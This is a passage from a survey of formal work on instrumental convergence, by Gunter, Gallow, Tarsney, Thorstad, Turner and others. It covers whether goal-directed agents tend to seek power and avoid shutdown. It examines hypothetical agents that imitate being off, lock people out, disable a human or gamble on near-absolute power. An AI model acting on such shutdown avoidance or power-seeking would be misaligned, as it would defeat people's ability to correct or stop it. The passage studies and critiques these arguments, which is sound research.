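Without that condition, the result fails because of what Gunter and colleagues call playing dead. They take a safe environment whose shutdown state has reward 0 and add a nearly identical state where the agent can earn a tiny reward and has a tiny chance at each step of becoming active again. If that chance is one in a million, the agent appears to be off for a million steps on average. They compare this to digital organisms that played dead in computational evolution experiments.

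In the construction, every route that used to lead to real shutdown leads to the imitation instead. No policy can reach the real shutdown state, so the failure doesn't depend on the agent preferring the imitation. The example shows that an environment without a working off switch can be arbitrarily close to an environment with one. If both states were available, an exactly optimal agent would still choose the imitation, since it is worth slightly more than 0.

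The definition of safety is also weak. If every action had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the robot and leaving it in Off, the environment would count as safe with N equal to a million, whatever the robot was trying to do. An agent can also resist shutdown for a while and still reach a safe state within N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point to a stricter standard, shutdown instructability, under which an agent must shut down whenever someone asks and not interfere with the decision to ask.

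Starting with a safe environment is a strong requirement, because the earlier theorems describe many environments where most reward functions favour staying on. One way to meet it is to make every reward negative except the reward for shutdown, which is 0. Earlier researchers had shown that an optimal agent with these rewards shuts down as soon as it can. Such an agent is fairly safe but useless, and Gunter and colleagues meant their framework to cover agents that do some work before shutting down.

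Their second result doesn't involve reward, so Turner's objection doesn't affect it. It concerns how much a fixed policy's probability of eventually shutting down can fall when its inputs change slightly. The policy could be a trained language model. Each state then includes an embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents its input internally, and the actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model can produce. The result requires that a small change in the embedding cause only a limited change in the model's next-token probabilities.

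For small enough changes, the fall in the probability of shutdown is less than the size of the change multiplied by

B = (1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of safe states

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the states from which the agent can still shut down. It is roughly the probability that an agent running at one step will still be running at the next. The size of a change depends on both how far the embeddings move and how much the transition probabilities change.

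| λ | B with one safe state | Largest fall for a change of size 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 10,100 | No useful limit |

The guarantee therefore weakens quickly for agents that run for a long time before they stop. It also weakens as the number of states grows, because the formula for the size of a change multiplies the movement of the embeddings by that number, and a language model has an enormous number of possible inputs. A tiny change can't make the probability of shutdown drop suddenly, but it can make it rise suddenly, for instance by adding a small chance of ending the run to every step.

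Gunter and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to matter in practice. They suggest testing whether real models still shut down under larger changes than the proofs cover. They also expect the problem to get harder as models improve. A more capable model is better at distinguishing a test from real use, so its embeddings of the two will be further apart and the guarantee will cover less. Developers can at least measure that distance.

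## Random goals in decision trees, 2024 to 2025

Bostrom claimed that some means are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Most of the theorems described so far restrict both the goals and the situations, because they assume either an MDP or, in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's case, a universe of regions and resources. In 2024 and 2025, two philosophers, J. Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney, asked how much of Bostrom's claim holds under fewer assumptions.

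Both used decision trees. A tree has choice points, where the agent picks a branch, chance points, where each branch has a fixed probability, and outcomes at the ends. The robot's building can be drawn as a small tree whose outcomes are Off, Kitchen and Lab. A goal assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and the agent follows the course with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. There is no discount rate, so a longer route is no worse than a shorter one unless the outcomes record its length. An observer who knows nothing about the goal treats the utilities as random.

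### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), divides Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power, technology and resources would be useful to have and the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. For example, being a billionaire would help most people with their aims, but few try to become one because trying takes a lot of time and usually fails. Gallow tests the second claim because, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also argues, it is the only one that predicts behaviour.

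The model has a finite number of "worlds", each a complete way for history to turn out, and the agent's desires give each world a number. Gallow's random desires meet three main conditions:

1. Every world has the same expected value, μ.
2. A world's value is as likely to exceed μ by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
3. The values of some worlds carry no information about the values of others.

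Some results also require that all the values come from the same normal distribution, the bell curve.

A world includes what the agent does, so two different acts never lead to the same world. Gallow calls this a grand-world decision and defends it with the example of an agent that most wants to calculate digits of π. Such an agent might prefer not to pause its calculations to seize more resources, and a model that left the agent's acts out of the worlds would rule out that preference in advance. The desires therefore resemble the goals over actions and observations that Turner considered in 2021. In a grand-world decision, every available act is the best one for infinitely many desires, so acts can be usefully compared only by how probable they are. An act counts as convergent if an agent with random desires chooses it from n acts with probability above 1/n.

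### The bias against chance

Gallow first proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two acts, A and B. The difference between their expected utilities is the sum, over all worlds W, of

(probability of W under A − probability of W under B) × value of W.

The bracketed differences add up to zero, so subtracting μ from every value leaves the sum unchanged. Each term is then distributed symmetrically about zero, and because the terms are independent, so is their sum.

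The second condition is essential. Suppose each world's value is the larger of two uniform draws between 0 and 1, so high values are more common than low ones. Then an act that leads to one world for certain has a 19/36 chance, slightly more than one half, of beating a fifty-fifty gamble between two other worlds. Turner had described the same effect in his forum post.

Even if each act has a 50% chance of beating any other, the acts may not be equally likely to be the best of all. The table shows three acts whose worlds have independent, normally distributed values.

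| Act | Spread of its expected utility | Chance of beating a given rival | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to one world for certain | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Leads to one of two worlds, equally likely | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Leads to one of four worlds, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The spread is the standard deviation divided by that of a single world's value, and it equals the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the act's worlds. An average of several random values usually lies close to μ, so a gamble is seldom the best or worst act. Gallow's own illustration has the same three percentages. In general, an act is more likely to be chosen the less it leaves to chance.

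This bias is limited, because each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best, which is 1/4 for three acts. An act that spreads its chances over a vast number of worlds has an expected utility very close to μ, so it is the best of three only when the other two have expected utilities below μ.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices

The other two biases appear when decisions come in sequence. Suppose an agent can either choose between prizes a and b with its present desires or first adopt new desires that will make it take a. It can reach three worlds: one where it keeps its desires and gets a, one where it keeps them and gets b, and one where it changes them and gets a. If the values of these worlds come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3. The calculation is the same as for the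 patient robot's choice between Corridor and Off.

Gallow expects this to hold for many other decisions, and considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this item in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby neglect the means to any goal it still has.

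The third bias of an agent with random desires is towards acts that leave it more choices. For example, a game might offer ten prizes, one a day. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. The first day's prize is the best of the ten with probability 1/10, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

Gallow uses Russian roulette to distinguish this from a bias towards survival. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. With normally distributed values and only one round on offer, it plays with probability 1/2. If surviving that round would give it the same choice once more, the probability of playing the first round rises to 0.64. The agent favours an act that may lead to more choices, even though the act may also kill it.

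### Why the biases may not lead to catastrophe

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine is an existential catastrophe. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that the machine would have random desires, but still finds the three biases too weak to support this conclusion.

One reason is that an outcome can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either. Similarly, a machine might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to garden, and still be very unlikely to exterminate humanity.

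It is also unclear which actions the biases favour. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them may leave a great deal to chance because it depends on how they respond. Agents also tend to force decisions on one another, so a future without people could contain fewer choices. If a machine improved its own intelligence, its later behaviour might be harder to foresee, and the first bias would then count against the improvement. As for preserving its desires, people could threaten a machine's desires in some ways and help to satisfy them in others.

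Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) are sympathetic to the related point that an AI system might want power, but not enough to cause human extinction for it. Similarly, a state may seek power without destroying its competitors, since it may give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

### Two plans or one first step

When Gallow posted *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]* for comments in June 2023, one reader objected that nothing in the models resembled acquiring technology or resources. The reader argued that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later, so results about one-off decisions are irrelevant to it.

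Gallow replied that the results extend to sequences of decisions, in a way that depends on how the agent treats its own plans. A resolute agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. Its choice among plans is a one-off decision, so any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred. A sophisticated agent chooses afresh at each point, based on what it predicts it will do later, so it faces a series of one-off decisions.

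*Instrumental Divergence* illustrates the difference with an agent that wants only paperclips and will soon be asked to hand one over. A reliable predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it was going to comply. The agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning what the predictor foresaw. Gallow assumes that the agent prefers acts that would be good news. While it doesn't know the prediction, handing over a paperclip is good news, because it indicates that the agent has the 100. Once it knows, handing one over just leaves it with one fewer. The sophisticated agent expects to refuse if it finds out, so it gives up the 90, hands over one and is left with 9. The resolute agent keeps the 90, hands over one as planned and is left with 99.

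Such cases are unusual. In a tree without predictors, an expected utility maximiser whose desires stay the same behaves the same way on either view, because the plan that was best at the start stays best at each later point. The reader's objection therefore doesn't depend on which kind of agent is meant.

The reader replied with an example of two plans, each a million steps long. One makes only small changes to the world. The other starts by improving technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. An agent with random desires may well be equally likely to prefer either plan, but almost all the best plans could still start with improving technology. In the example with ten prizes, any two plans are equally likely to be preferred, yet nine of the ten start by waiting. The reader concluded that we should count first steps instead, and that a first step is convergent if the agent takes it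 more than 1/n of the time.

Gallow had already accepted part of this. An early act that opens up more choices is more likely because more plans include it. But those plans may also leave more to chance, which makes them less likely, and Gallow had no idea which effect would be larger in the reader's example. The reader then proposed removing both effects by making every act's result certain and giving the agent the same number of options whether or not it improved its technology.

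Whether any bias remains depends on the third condition, that the values of different worlds are independent. If they are independent and all come from the same distribution, every complete plan is equally likely to be the best. When every first step also leads to the same number of plans, improving technology is no more likely to be the best first step than any other.

The result changes if similar worlds have similar values. Suppose an agent adjusts a dial that starts at 0. With its present tools it can move the dial to −1 or 1, and with better tools it can move it to −10 or 10. If the four positions have independent values, each set of tools gives the best result half the time. But if −1 and 1 are so close that they have practically the same value, there are only three different values, and the better tools lead to two of them. The agent then gets the better tools with probability 2/3.

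Several readers thought Gallow's independence condition was badly wrong for this reason. Gallow had chosen what seemed the most natural way to spread probability over desires, and asked critics to propose a better one.

### Tarsney's random agents

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* doesn't assume independence. It has a finite set of at least three outcomes and requires a random utility function to come from a distribution that meets three conditions:

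1. It is symmetric, which means that reassigning the same utilities among the outcomes doesn't change their probability.
2. It is regular, which means that no range of possible utilities has probability zero if it has any volume at all.
3. It is almost surely non-uniform, which means that the probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero.

The first two conditions express ignorance of the goal. The third excludes agents without preferences, which Tarsney doesn't count as having goals. A random agent has a utility function of this kind and breaks ties at random.

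Suppose such an agent must choose between two acts, and some relation ranks the situation after one above the situation after the other. The relation is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must be true for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Gallow asked only whether an act has a better than even share of the probability under one kind of distribution.

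Power here is the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Each strategy available from a given point in the tree leads to a lottery. With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty of one outcome, and the lotteries available to the agent form a region of the triangle. Tarsney defines four ways for one region to give more power than another.

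| Relation | The region with more power | Convergence claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Contains all of the other region, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Contains all of the other region, away from its own edges | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Contains a relabelled copy of the other region, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Contains a relabelled copy, away from its own edges | Strict |

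### Inclusion and interiority

The proof of Proposition 1, on inclusion, starts from the fact that the larger region always contains a lottery at least as good as the best one in the smaller region. The larger region also contains a lottery outside the smaller one, and a theorem of geometry guarantees that some utility function ranks this lottery above everything in the smaller region. Slightly different utility functions also rank it above everything there. By regularity, these functions together have a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that the larger region contains a lottery strictly better than any in the smaller region.

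For example, suppose the robot can commit to Kitchen now, or wait and then choose between Kitchen and Lab. If it prefers Lab, it waits. If it prefers Kitchen, committing and waiting are equally good, so it tosses a coin. It therefore waits with probability 3/4 under any symmetric distribution without ties between the rooms.

The coin toss disappears when every lottery available without money lies in the interior of the set available with it. Suppose an agent picks one of three outcomes to aim for. Without money, it gets that outcome with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4. With money, these probabilities become 0.8 and 0.1. The interiority condition then holds, so the agent can use money to improve slightly on any lottery available without it, by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This is possible for every agent that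 isn't indifferent among all three outcomes, which proves Proposition 2.

Such an agent will also take risks to gain power. If the three utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, the agent's expected utility is 0.625 without money and 0.85 with it. It would accept up to a 26 per cent risk of its worst outcome to get the money. In the robot's case, by contrast, an agent that prefers Kitchen would accept no risk to keep its choice open.

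Tarsney argues that the two relations cover several of the means on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and a living agent could often bring about the same one by doing nothing. An agent that gains information without giving anything up can ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so such information never shrinks its region. Gallow, by contrast, suggests that greater intelligence may leave more to chance, which would count against seeking it. All-purpose resources such as money and energy help an agent whatever it aims for, although Tarsney says this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

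These results could be called trivial. Gallow had written that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, and that birthday candles are useful in the same sense if having them requires no sacrifice. Tarsney accepts that the proofs are elementary and that real choices rarely satisfy either relation, since almost every act closes off some option. The defence is that such idealised results can still describe real choices approximately.

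### Relabelled regions

The two permuted relations are easier to satisfy, because they don't depend on which outcomes an agent can bring about. Moving to Corridor gives the robot more power than moving to Off under permuted inclusion, since swapping Off with Kitchen puts Off's only lottery into Corridor's region.

In Proposition 3, symmetry makes a region and its relabelled copy equally likely to contain the better lottery, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive. But the added lotteries may not change any agent's choice. In Tarsney's counterexample to strict convergence, going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 (the first lottery with X and Y swapped) and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers X to Y goes up, and one that prefers Y to X goes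 down. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have gone down without it.

The argument for Proposition 4 starts with an agent for whom the smaller region and its relabelled copy are equally good. The copy lies away from the edges of the larger region, so this agent can do strictly better in the larger region than in either. An agent that slightly prefers the smaller region to its copy will therefore still choose the larger one. Such agents have positive probability, and they make the larger region more likely to be chosen than the smaller one, instead of equally likely.

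As stated in June 2025, both propositions allow any relabelling, which is too broad. The relabelling must be an involution, which only swaps things in pairs, as the 2021 theorems required. For example, suppose one lottery gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and rotating these gives a second lottery with probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Each lottery is a relabelled copy of the other, so by the propositions each should be at least as likely to be chosen as the other. Suppose also that two of the outcomes have utility 1 and the third has utility 0.

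| Outcome with utility 0 | First lottery | Rotated lottery |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Y | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Z | 5/6 | 2/3 |

If each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one, the agent chooses the first lottery two-thirds of the time. This distribution isn't regular, but regular ones can come arbitrarily close to it. Proposition 4 fails in the same way, since surrounding the rotated lottery with a small region of extra options gives it more power but not enough extra value to win. The proofs of both propositions work if the relabelling is an involution.

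### Why no ranking by power is complete

Many pairs of situations stand in none of the four relations. A complete ranking, perhaps by a numerical measure of power, would be more useful for prediction, but Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no complete ranking is even weakly convergent.

With three outcomes, the proof compares two abilities. The first lets an agent remove any one outcome and get each of the other two with probability 1/2. The second lets it boost any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others. Scaling the utilities so that the best outcome has 1 and the worst has 0 leaves only the middle utility free to vary.

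| Utility of the middle outcome | Remove the worst | Boost the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/10 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that likes all but one outcome gets 1 by removing the exception, but only 4/5 by boosting an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 3/5 by boosting it, but only 1/2 by removing another. A distribution can meet all three conditions and still make nearly every agent the first kind, or nearly every agent the second. So whichever ability a ranking places higher, random agents will usually choose the other under one of these distributions.

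Tarsney considers one natural measure, which is the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets. It is 0.69 for the ability to remove an outcome and 0.65 for the ability to boost one, so it ranks removal higher. This is the wrong prediction for agents that like only one outcome.

Turner and colleagues' POWER gives every state a number, but it avoids the problem only by requiring a distribution first. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the middle one is equally likely to lie anywhere between the other two, so an agent prefers removal with probability 2/3. This prediction depends on the distribution being uniform and can't be derived from symmetry alone.

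### Comparison with the theorems about MDPs

| | 2021 theorems | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent values | States, each time it visits them | Complete histories, including its acts | Final outcomes |
| Goals considered | Every reassignment of the same rewards | Independent values, symmetric around one mean | Any symmetric, regular distribution |
| Two acts can lead to the same result | Yes | No | Yes |
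| A delay matters | Yes, except for average reward | Only through the value of the history | Only if the outcomes record it |

Tarsney's results most closely match the 2021 theorem about where an agent ends up in the long run. A lottery works like a recurrent state distribution, with probabilities in place of shares of time. Tarsney's symmetry condition also gives every member of an orbit the same probability, so a claim that must hold for every symmetric distribution has to hold within each orbit, as the 2021 claims do. Removing and boosting would also defeat a comparison by orbits, because all the reassignments of a given set of utilities favour the same ability.

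Tarsney's framework is simpler because the agent compares only two acts, so a third act can't change the result as the third door did in the three-door hall. It also doesn't require matching journeys step by step, which was the hardest condition to satisfy in the theorems that cover every discount rate. But it doesn't account for impatience, so an agent in a tree will wait a thousand years for a slightly better outcome unless the length of the wait is part of the outcome.

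Including such details weakens the general guarantee. If every outcome included the agent's first act, as Gallow's worlds do, no lottery would be available after both acts. Neither region could then contain the other, and neither could have an interior, because each would leave out some outcomes. The two could be ranked only by permuted inclusion, which guarantees only weak convergence. Convergence can still be stronger in particular choices, and Corridor remains more likely than Off.

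Tarsney acknowledges that agents may have preferences about their own acts, which would rule out absolute convergence because an agent could dislike seeking power so much that it would refuse to do so whatever the benefit. Weak and strict convergence might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences has no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it.

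None of the three approaches allows for similar outcomes having similar values. Gallow assumes that utilities are independent. Tarsney allows them to be correlated, but symmetry then requires the correlation to be the same for every pair of outcomes, however similar they are. The 2021 theorems rely on reassigning rewards among states regardless of what the states are like. All three therefore leave out the information that made the better tools worth having in the dial example.

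### Near-absolute power

Every agent ranks absolute power at the top, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can choose its favourite outcome, so no other situation can have a higher expected utility. Agents that want to remove an outcome and agents that want to boost one no longer disagree, because absolute power includes both abilities.

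No real agent will have absolute power, but one that can bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost as well off, because small changes in the available probabilities change expected utility only slightly. If the agent's best outcome has utility 1, its worst has utility 0, and it can get whatever it chooses with probability 0.99, it can achieve an expected utility of at least 0.99.

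The results therefore predict more in some futures than in others. If some AI systems will have a good chance of near-absolute power, Tarsney thinks most expected utility maximisers will find it tempting, unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides of trying are very large. The results may reveal little about what agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

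An agent can have absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's power. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends order a pizza together and each would go along with any topping that another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and won't defer to one another can't all have such power, but Tarsney leaves open when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

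Tarsney also leaves open how often an agent would gamble on absolute power with only a limited chance of success, and considers this the most interesting thing to calculate. The answer depends heavily on what happens if the agent fails. Suppose there are very many outcomes, with independent utilities uniform between 0 and 1. If the agent does nothing, it gets a fixed outcome. If it tries for absolute power, it succeeds with probability q and otherwise gets a different fixed outcome, such as being switched off. The agent tries with probability (1 + q)/2, which is 0.55 for a one-in-ten chance of success. It tries more often than not even when success is very unlikely, because an agent with random goals is as likely to prefer the result of failure as the result of doing nothing. If failure instead always gives the agent its worst outcome, the probability that it tries is only q, or 0.10.

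## The dispute over what counting goals can predict, 2024 to 2026

We can learn little about an agent from the probability that one with random goals would gamble on absolute power, unless its goals really are roughly random. The same issue applies to the orbit theorems, because forecasting from a count requires deciding how much weight to give each reassignment of rewards. Between 2024 and 2026, philosophers and machine learning researchers argued about whether anyone has good grounds for choosing those weights.

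### From a count to a forecast

Suppose that, of the reward functions an agent might have, N(X) favour action X and N(Y) favour action Y. Let p(X) be the average probability of a reward function in the first group, and p(Y) the average in the second. Then

odds of X over Y = N(X)/N(Y) × p(X)/p(Y)

An orbit theorem sets a lower bound on the first ratio but doesn't constrain the second. For the patient robot at Start, the first ratio is 2, because Corridor is optimal in four of the six ways to assign three different rewards. The robot will probably shut down if designers are more than twice as likely to pick a given reward function favouring Off as a given one favouring Corridor. Where a theorem guarantees only half of each orbit, the first ratio may be 1, and even a slight preference among designers can reverse the forecast.

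Turner and colleagues' caveat about equal counting shows that they were aware of this in 2021. They write that someone with no prior information should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when the theorems' conditions hold. But people have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

The paper adds that it may still be hard to find members of the orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is a claim about the second ratio, and the theorems neither support nor undermine it. The paper also states that its results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

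### What an argument for catastrophe needs

The most detailed criticism of the theorems as forecasts comes from David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. His 2024 paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges to the theorems of Turner's group and of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. The 2026 revision, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concentrates on the 2021 theorems and makes three objections. Like Gallow's work, both versions separate the claim that some means are widely useful (Goal Realization) from the claim that agents would probably pursue them (Goal Pursuit). They add a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue these means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

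Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter to Thorstad. Similarly, an agent with several goals can find power useful and still refuse to seriously compromise its other goals to get it.

An invented variation on the robot's choice shows how much a penalty for avoiding Off matters. Suppose the patient robot can avoid Off only by locking people out of the building, which reduces its reward by c. It locks them out only if the best room's reward exceeds Off's by at least c. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 and there are two rooms, the probability of this is 0.67 when c is 0 and 0.42 when c is 0.25. Adding rooms brings the best room's reward closer to 1, but the probability only approaches 1 − c. When c is 0.5, the robot therefore locks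 people out at most half the time, however many rooms it could gain access to.

In an MDP, a robot's dislike of harming people would appear as lower rewards for the states where people are locked out. The count in the orbit theorems also includes reward functions that move those lower rewards to other states, so it gives a robot that dislikes harming people the same weight as one that dislikes helping them.

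Even Goal Realization is less clear than it looks. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. A natural answer is that the action makes success more likely than some baseline would, but doing nothing can't always be that baseline. If a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes the goal, even though it can't make success more likely than itself.

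Sharadin's preferred version of the probabilistic account always compares two actions. One action promotes a goal relative to another if it makes success more probable. The claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until someone names the alternative. Sharadin concludes that neither this account nor its main rival supports Bostrom's worrying conclusion.

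The 2021 theorems avoid the baseline problem because they always compare one action or set of end points with another. But their conclusions apply only to the options compared, so a result about going right rather than shutting down doesn't establish whether seizing resources is better than buying them or asking for help. Sharadin also thinks that any reasons to acquire extreme resources are probably very weak. Optimality probability doesn't measure the strength of those reasons, because it doesn't depend on how much better the optimal action is than the alternatives.

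### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

Thorstad first objects that the theorems concern shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe concerns disempowerment. On Thorstad's reading, the theorems are most useful for showing that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will resist being switched off. That would answer someone who thinks the off switch makes such agents harmless, but it wouldn't show that agents will have such goals. Turner and colleagues offer only their conjecture about resources to connect shutdown with disempowerment.

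One argument Thorstad considers for the conjecture is that an agent that wants to keep its options open might take as many resources as it could, partly to stop people from closing those options. But Gallow's work gives reasons to doubt this, since a world without people might offer an agent fewer choices. A tendency to keep options open is also different from a tendency to make them as secure as possible, and neither implies that an agent would cause a catastrophe for the sake of its options.

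The other way is to point out that the agents in the theorems tend to seek POWER. But POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales also has reason to put itself in a good position to save them.

The best reply is Russell's example of a coffee robot that disables a human even though its only goal is to get coffee. An agent can act against people because it resists shutdown, and resisting shutdown can protect an agent that is already working against them. The 2021 corollary about shutdown also doesn't assume that the agent aims to disempower anyone.

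This closes only part of the gap. Russell's MDP includes a button that disables the human without interfering with the robot's objective. In other environments, an agent might avoid shutdown by doing its job well or by moving out of reach, and the corollary would still hold. To conclude that the agent would disempower humanity, one would have to show that its best way to stay on requires doing so, and that the consequences would not be bad enough for its objective to make shutdown preferable.

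### Dreamland

Thorstad also doubts that the danger would remain after a simple change to the environment. The change replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Within Dreamland, the agent can stay in its current state or move to any other in one step. Each of these states represents a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep.

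In the environment that starts at Fork, two dream states match the right side exactly, because the agent can stay in the first, move to the second or alternate. With three or more dream states, Dreamland contains a copy of everything on the right and additional options. Proposition 6.9 then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as going right, in every orbit and at every discount rate. The table shows where an agent that maximises average reward ends up when rewards are IID and uniform.

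| States in Dreamland | Left side | Right side | Dreamland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The guarantee for every orbit also reverses. Any four dream states can stand in for Left, Alcove, Right and Porch, so twelve of them provide three separate copies of everything outside. By the 2022 theorem, reward functions that favour Dreamland then outnumber those that favour staying out by at least three to one, the same ratio the theorem guaranteed for avoiding Shutdown.

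Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers can easily fix the problem by telling their agents about it. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them similarly, they abandon the way of counting that led to the conclusion about shutdown.

Turner, writing as turntrout, discussed a similar case about Pac-Man in the post *MDPs are not subjective*. He considered the suggestion that death by the red ghost might correspond to 5 googolplex different states. He agreed that optimal policies would then tend to make Pac-Man die immediately, because death would lead to so many choices. But he said the suggestion is a testable claim about how the agent represents the game, and a false one.

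Turner's answer for Dreamland depends on how the agent represents it. If the agent's reward function can give every dream state a different value, most reward functions favour going in. If the agent represents all of Dreamland as one state, the original count still applies. Suppose an observer assigns probability q to the agent being able to tell 100 dream states apart, and assumes that it otherwise treats them as one. The probability that the agent enters is then about 0.24 + 0.74q, which passes one half when q is about 0.36.

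The remaining objection is that the danger has an easy fix. A defender of Turner could answer that agents are drawn to Dreamland only if their rewards are as likely to fall there as anywhere else. A company that wants a robot to deliver parcels will reward it for delivered parcels, so the robot will keep delivering them however many worthless dream states are available. I find no error in the arithmetic of this answer, but it weakens the defence because it relies on knowing which reward functions designers would choose. Anyone who knows that can predict how the robot will respond to shutdown without counting reassignments.

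Dreamland also shows that an agent can have high POWER without having power over people. An agent in a Dreamland of twelve states can only choose which sheep to count, but with uniformly distributed rewards its POWER is 12/13, compared with 2/3 for an agent in Right.

### Which states count as different

Every count depends on the model's list of states. The table gives the probability that Corridor is optimal for the patient robot under five descriptions of the same building. The robot can go to Off, or through Corridor to Kitchen or Lab. Rewards are again IID and uniform.

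| How the model describes the end states | Probability that Corridor is optimal |
|---|---|
| Off is one state | 0.67 |
| Off is two states, light on or off, and the robot chooses | 0.50 |
| Off is two states, light on or off, and chance decides | 0.71 |
| Off has ten lights, and the robot sets each one | 0.002 |
| Off, Kitchen and Lab each have ten lights, and the robot sets each one | 0.67 |

Ten lights have 1,024 settings, so in the fourth row the robot has 1,024 ways to be off and two ways to stay on. In the last row, the extra detail multiplies the options on both sides equally, so it cancels out. When chance sets the light, splitting Off makes it less attractive, because the robot gets only an average of two rewards. Extra detail therefore favours the side where the agent has more control over that detail.

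The forum version of Turner's post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, answers several people who thought such choices were subjective. One of them, the commenter ofer, had argued that POWER depends on arbitrary design choices unless the reward distribution is well chosen. Turner thinks an agent's encoding of states and actions and the workings of its environment together determine the model, so people can be uncertain about the encoding but can't choose it to suit their argument.

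This is a good answer for a simple program whose reward function takes a numbered state as its input, since anyone can look up the list of states. It is less conclusive for a robot with a camera, whose encoding may distinguish two images that differ in one pixel. Reward functions that depend on that pixel then exist, but hardly any designer would write one. The encoding determines how many reward functions fall on each side, but not how likely they are.

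*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle and a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side depends on what one picks uniformly at random. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two end points, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint inside the circle.

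The orbit theorems avoid one form of this paradox. The patient robot enters Corridor with probability 2/3 whether an observer spreads probability evenly over rewards or over their squares, because squaring positive rewards doesn't change which end state has the highest reward. The theorems hold for every set of reward values, so the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. The choice of states still produces the paradox, because reassigning rewards among three end states spreads probability differently from reassigning them among 1,026.

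### How an agent would act with other values

Thorstad's last objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the states. The example uses the 2021 paper's version of the left-right environment, which has eight states: shutdown, the start, and an entrance and two further states on each side. The agent values shutdown at 3, the start and both entrances at 0, the two further states on the left at 2 each, and the two on the right at 1 each. It prefers shutdown, where it gets 3 at every step, to either side.

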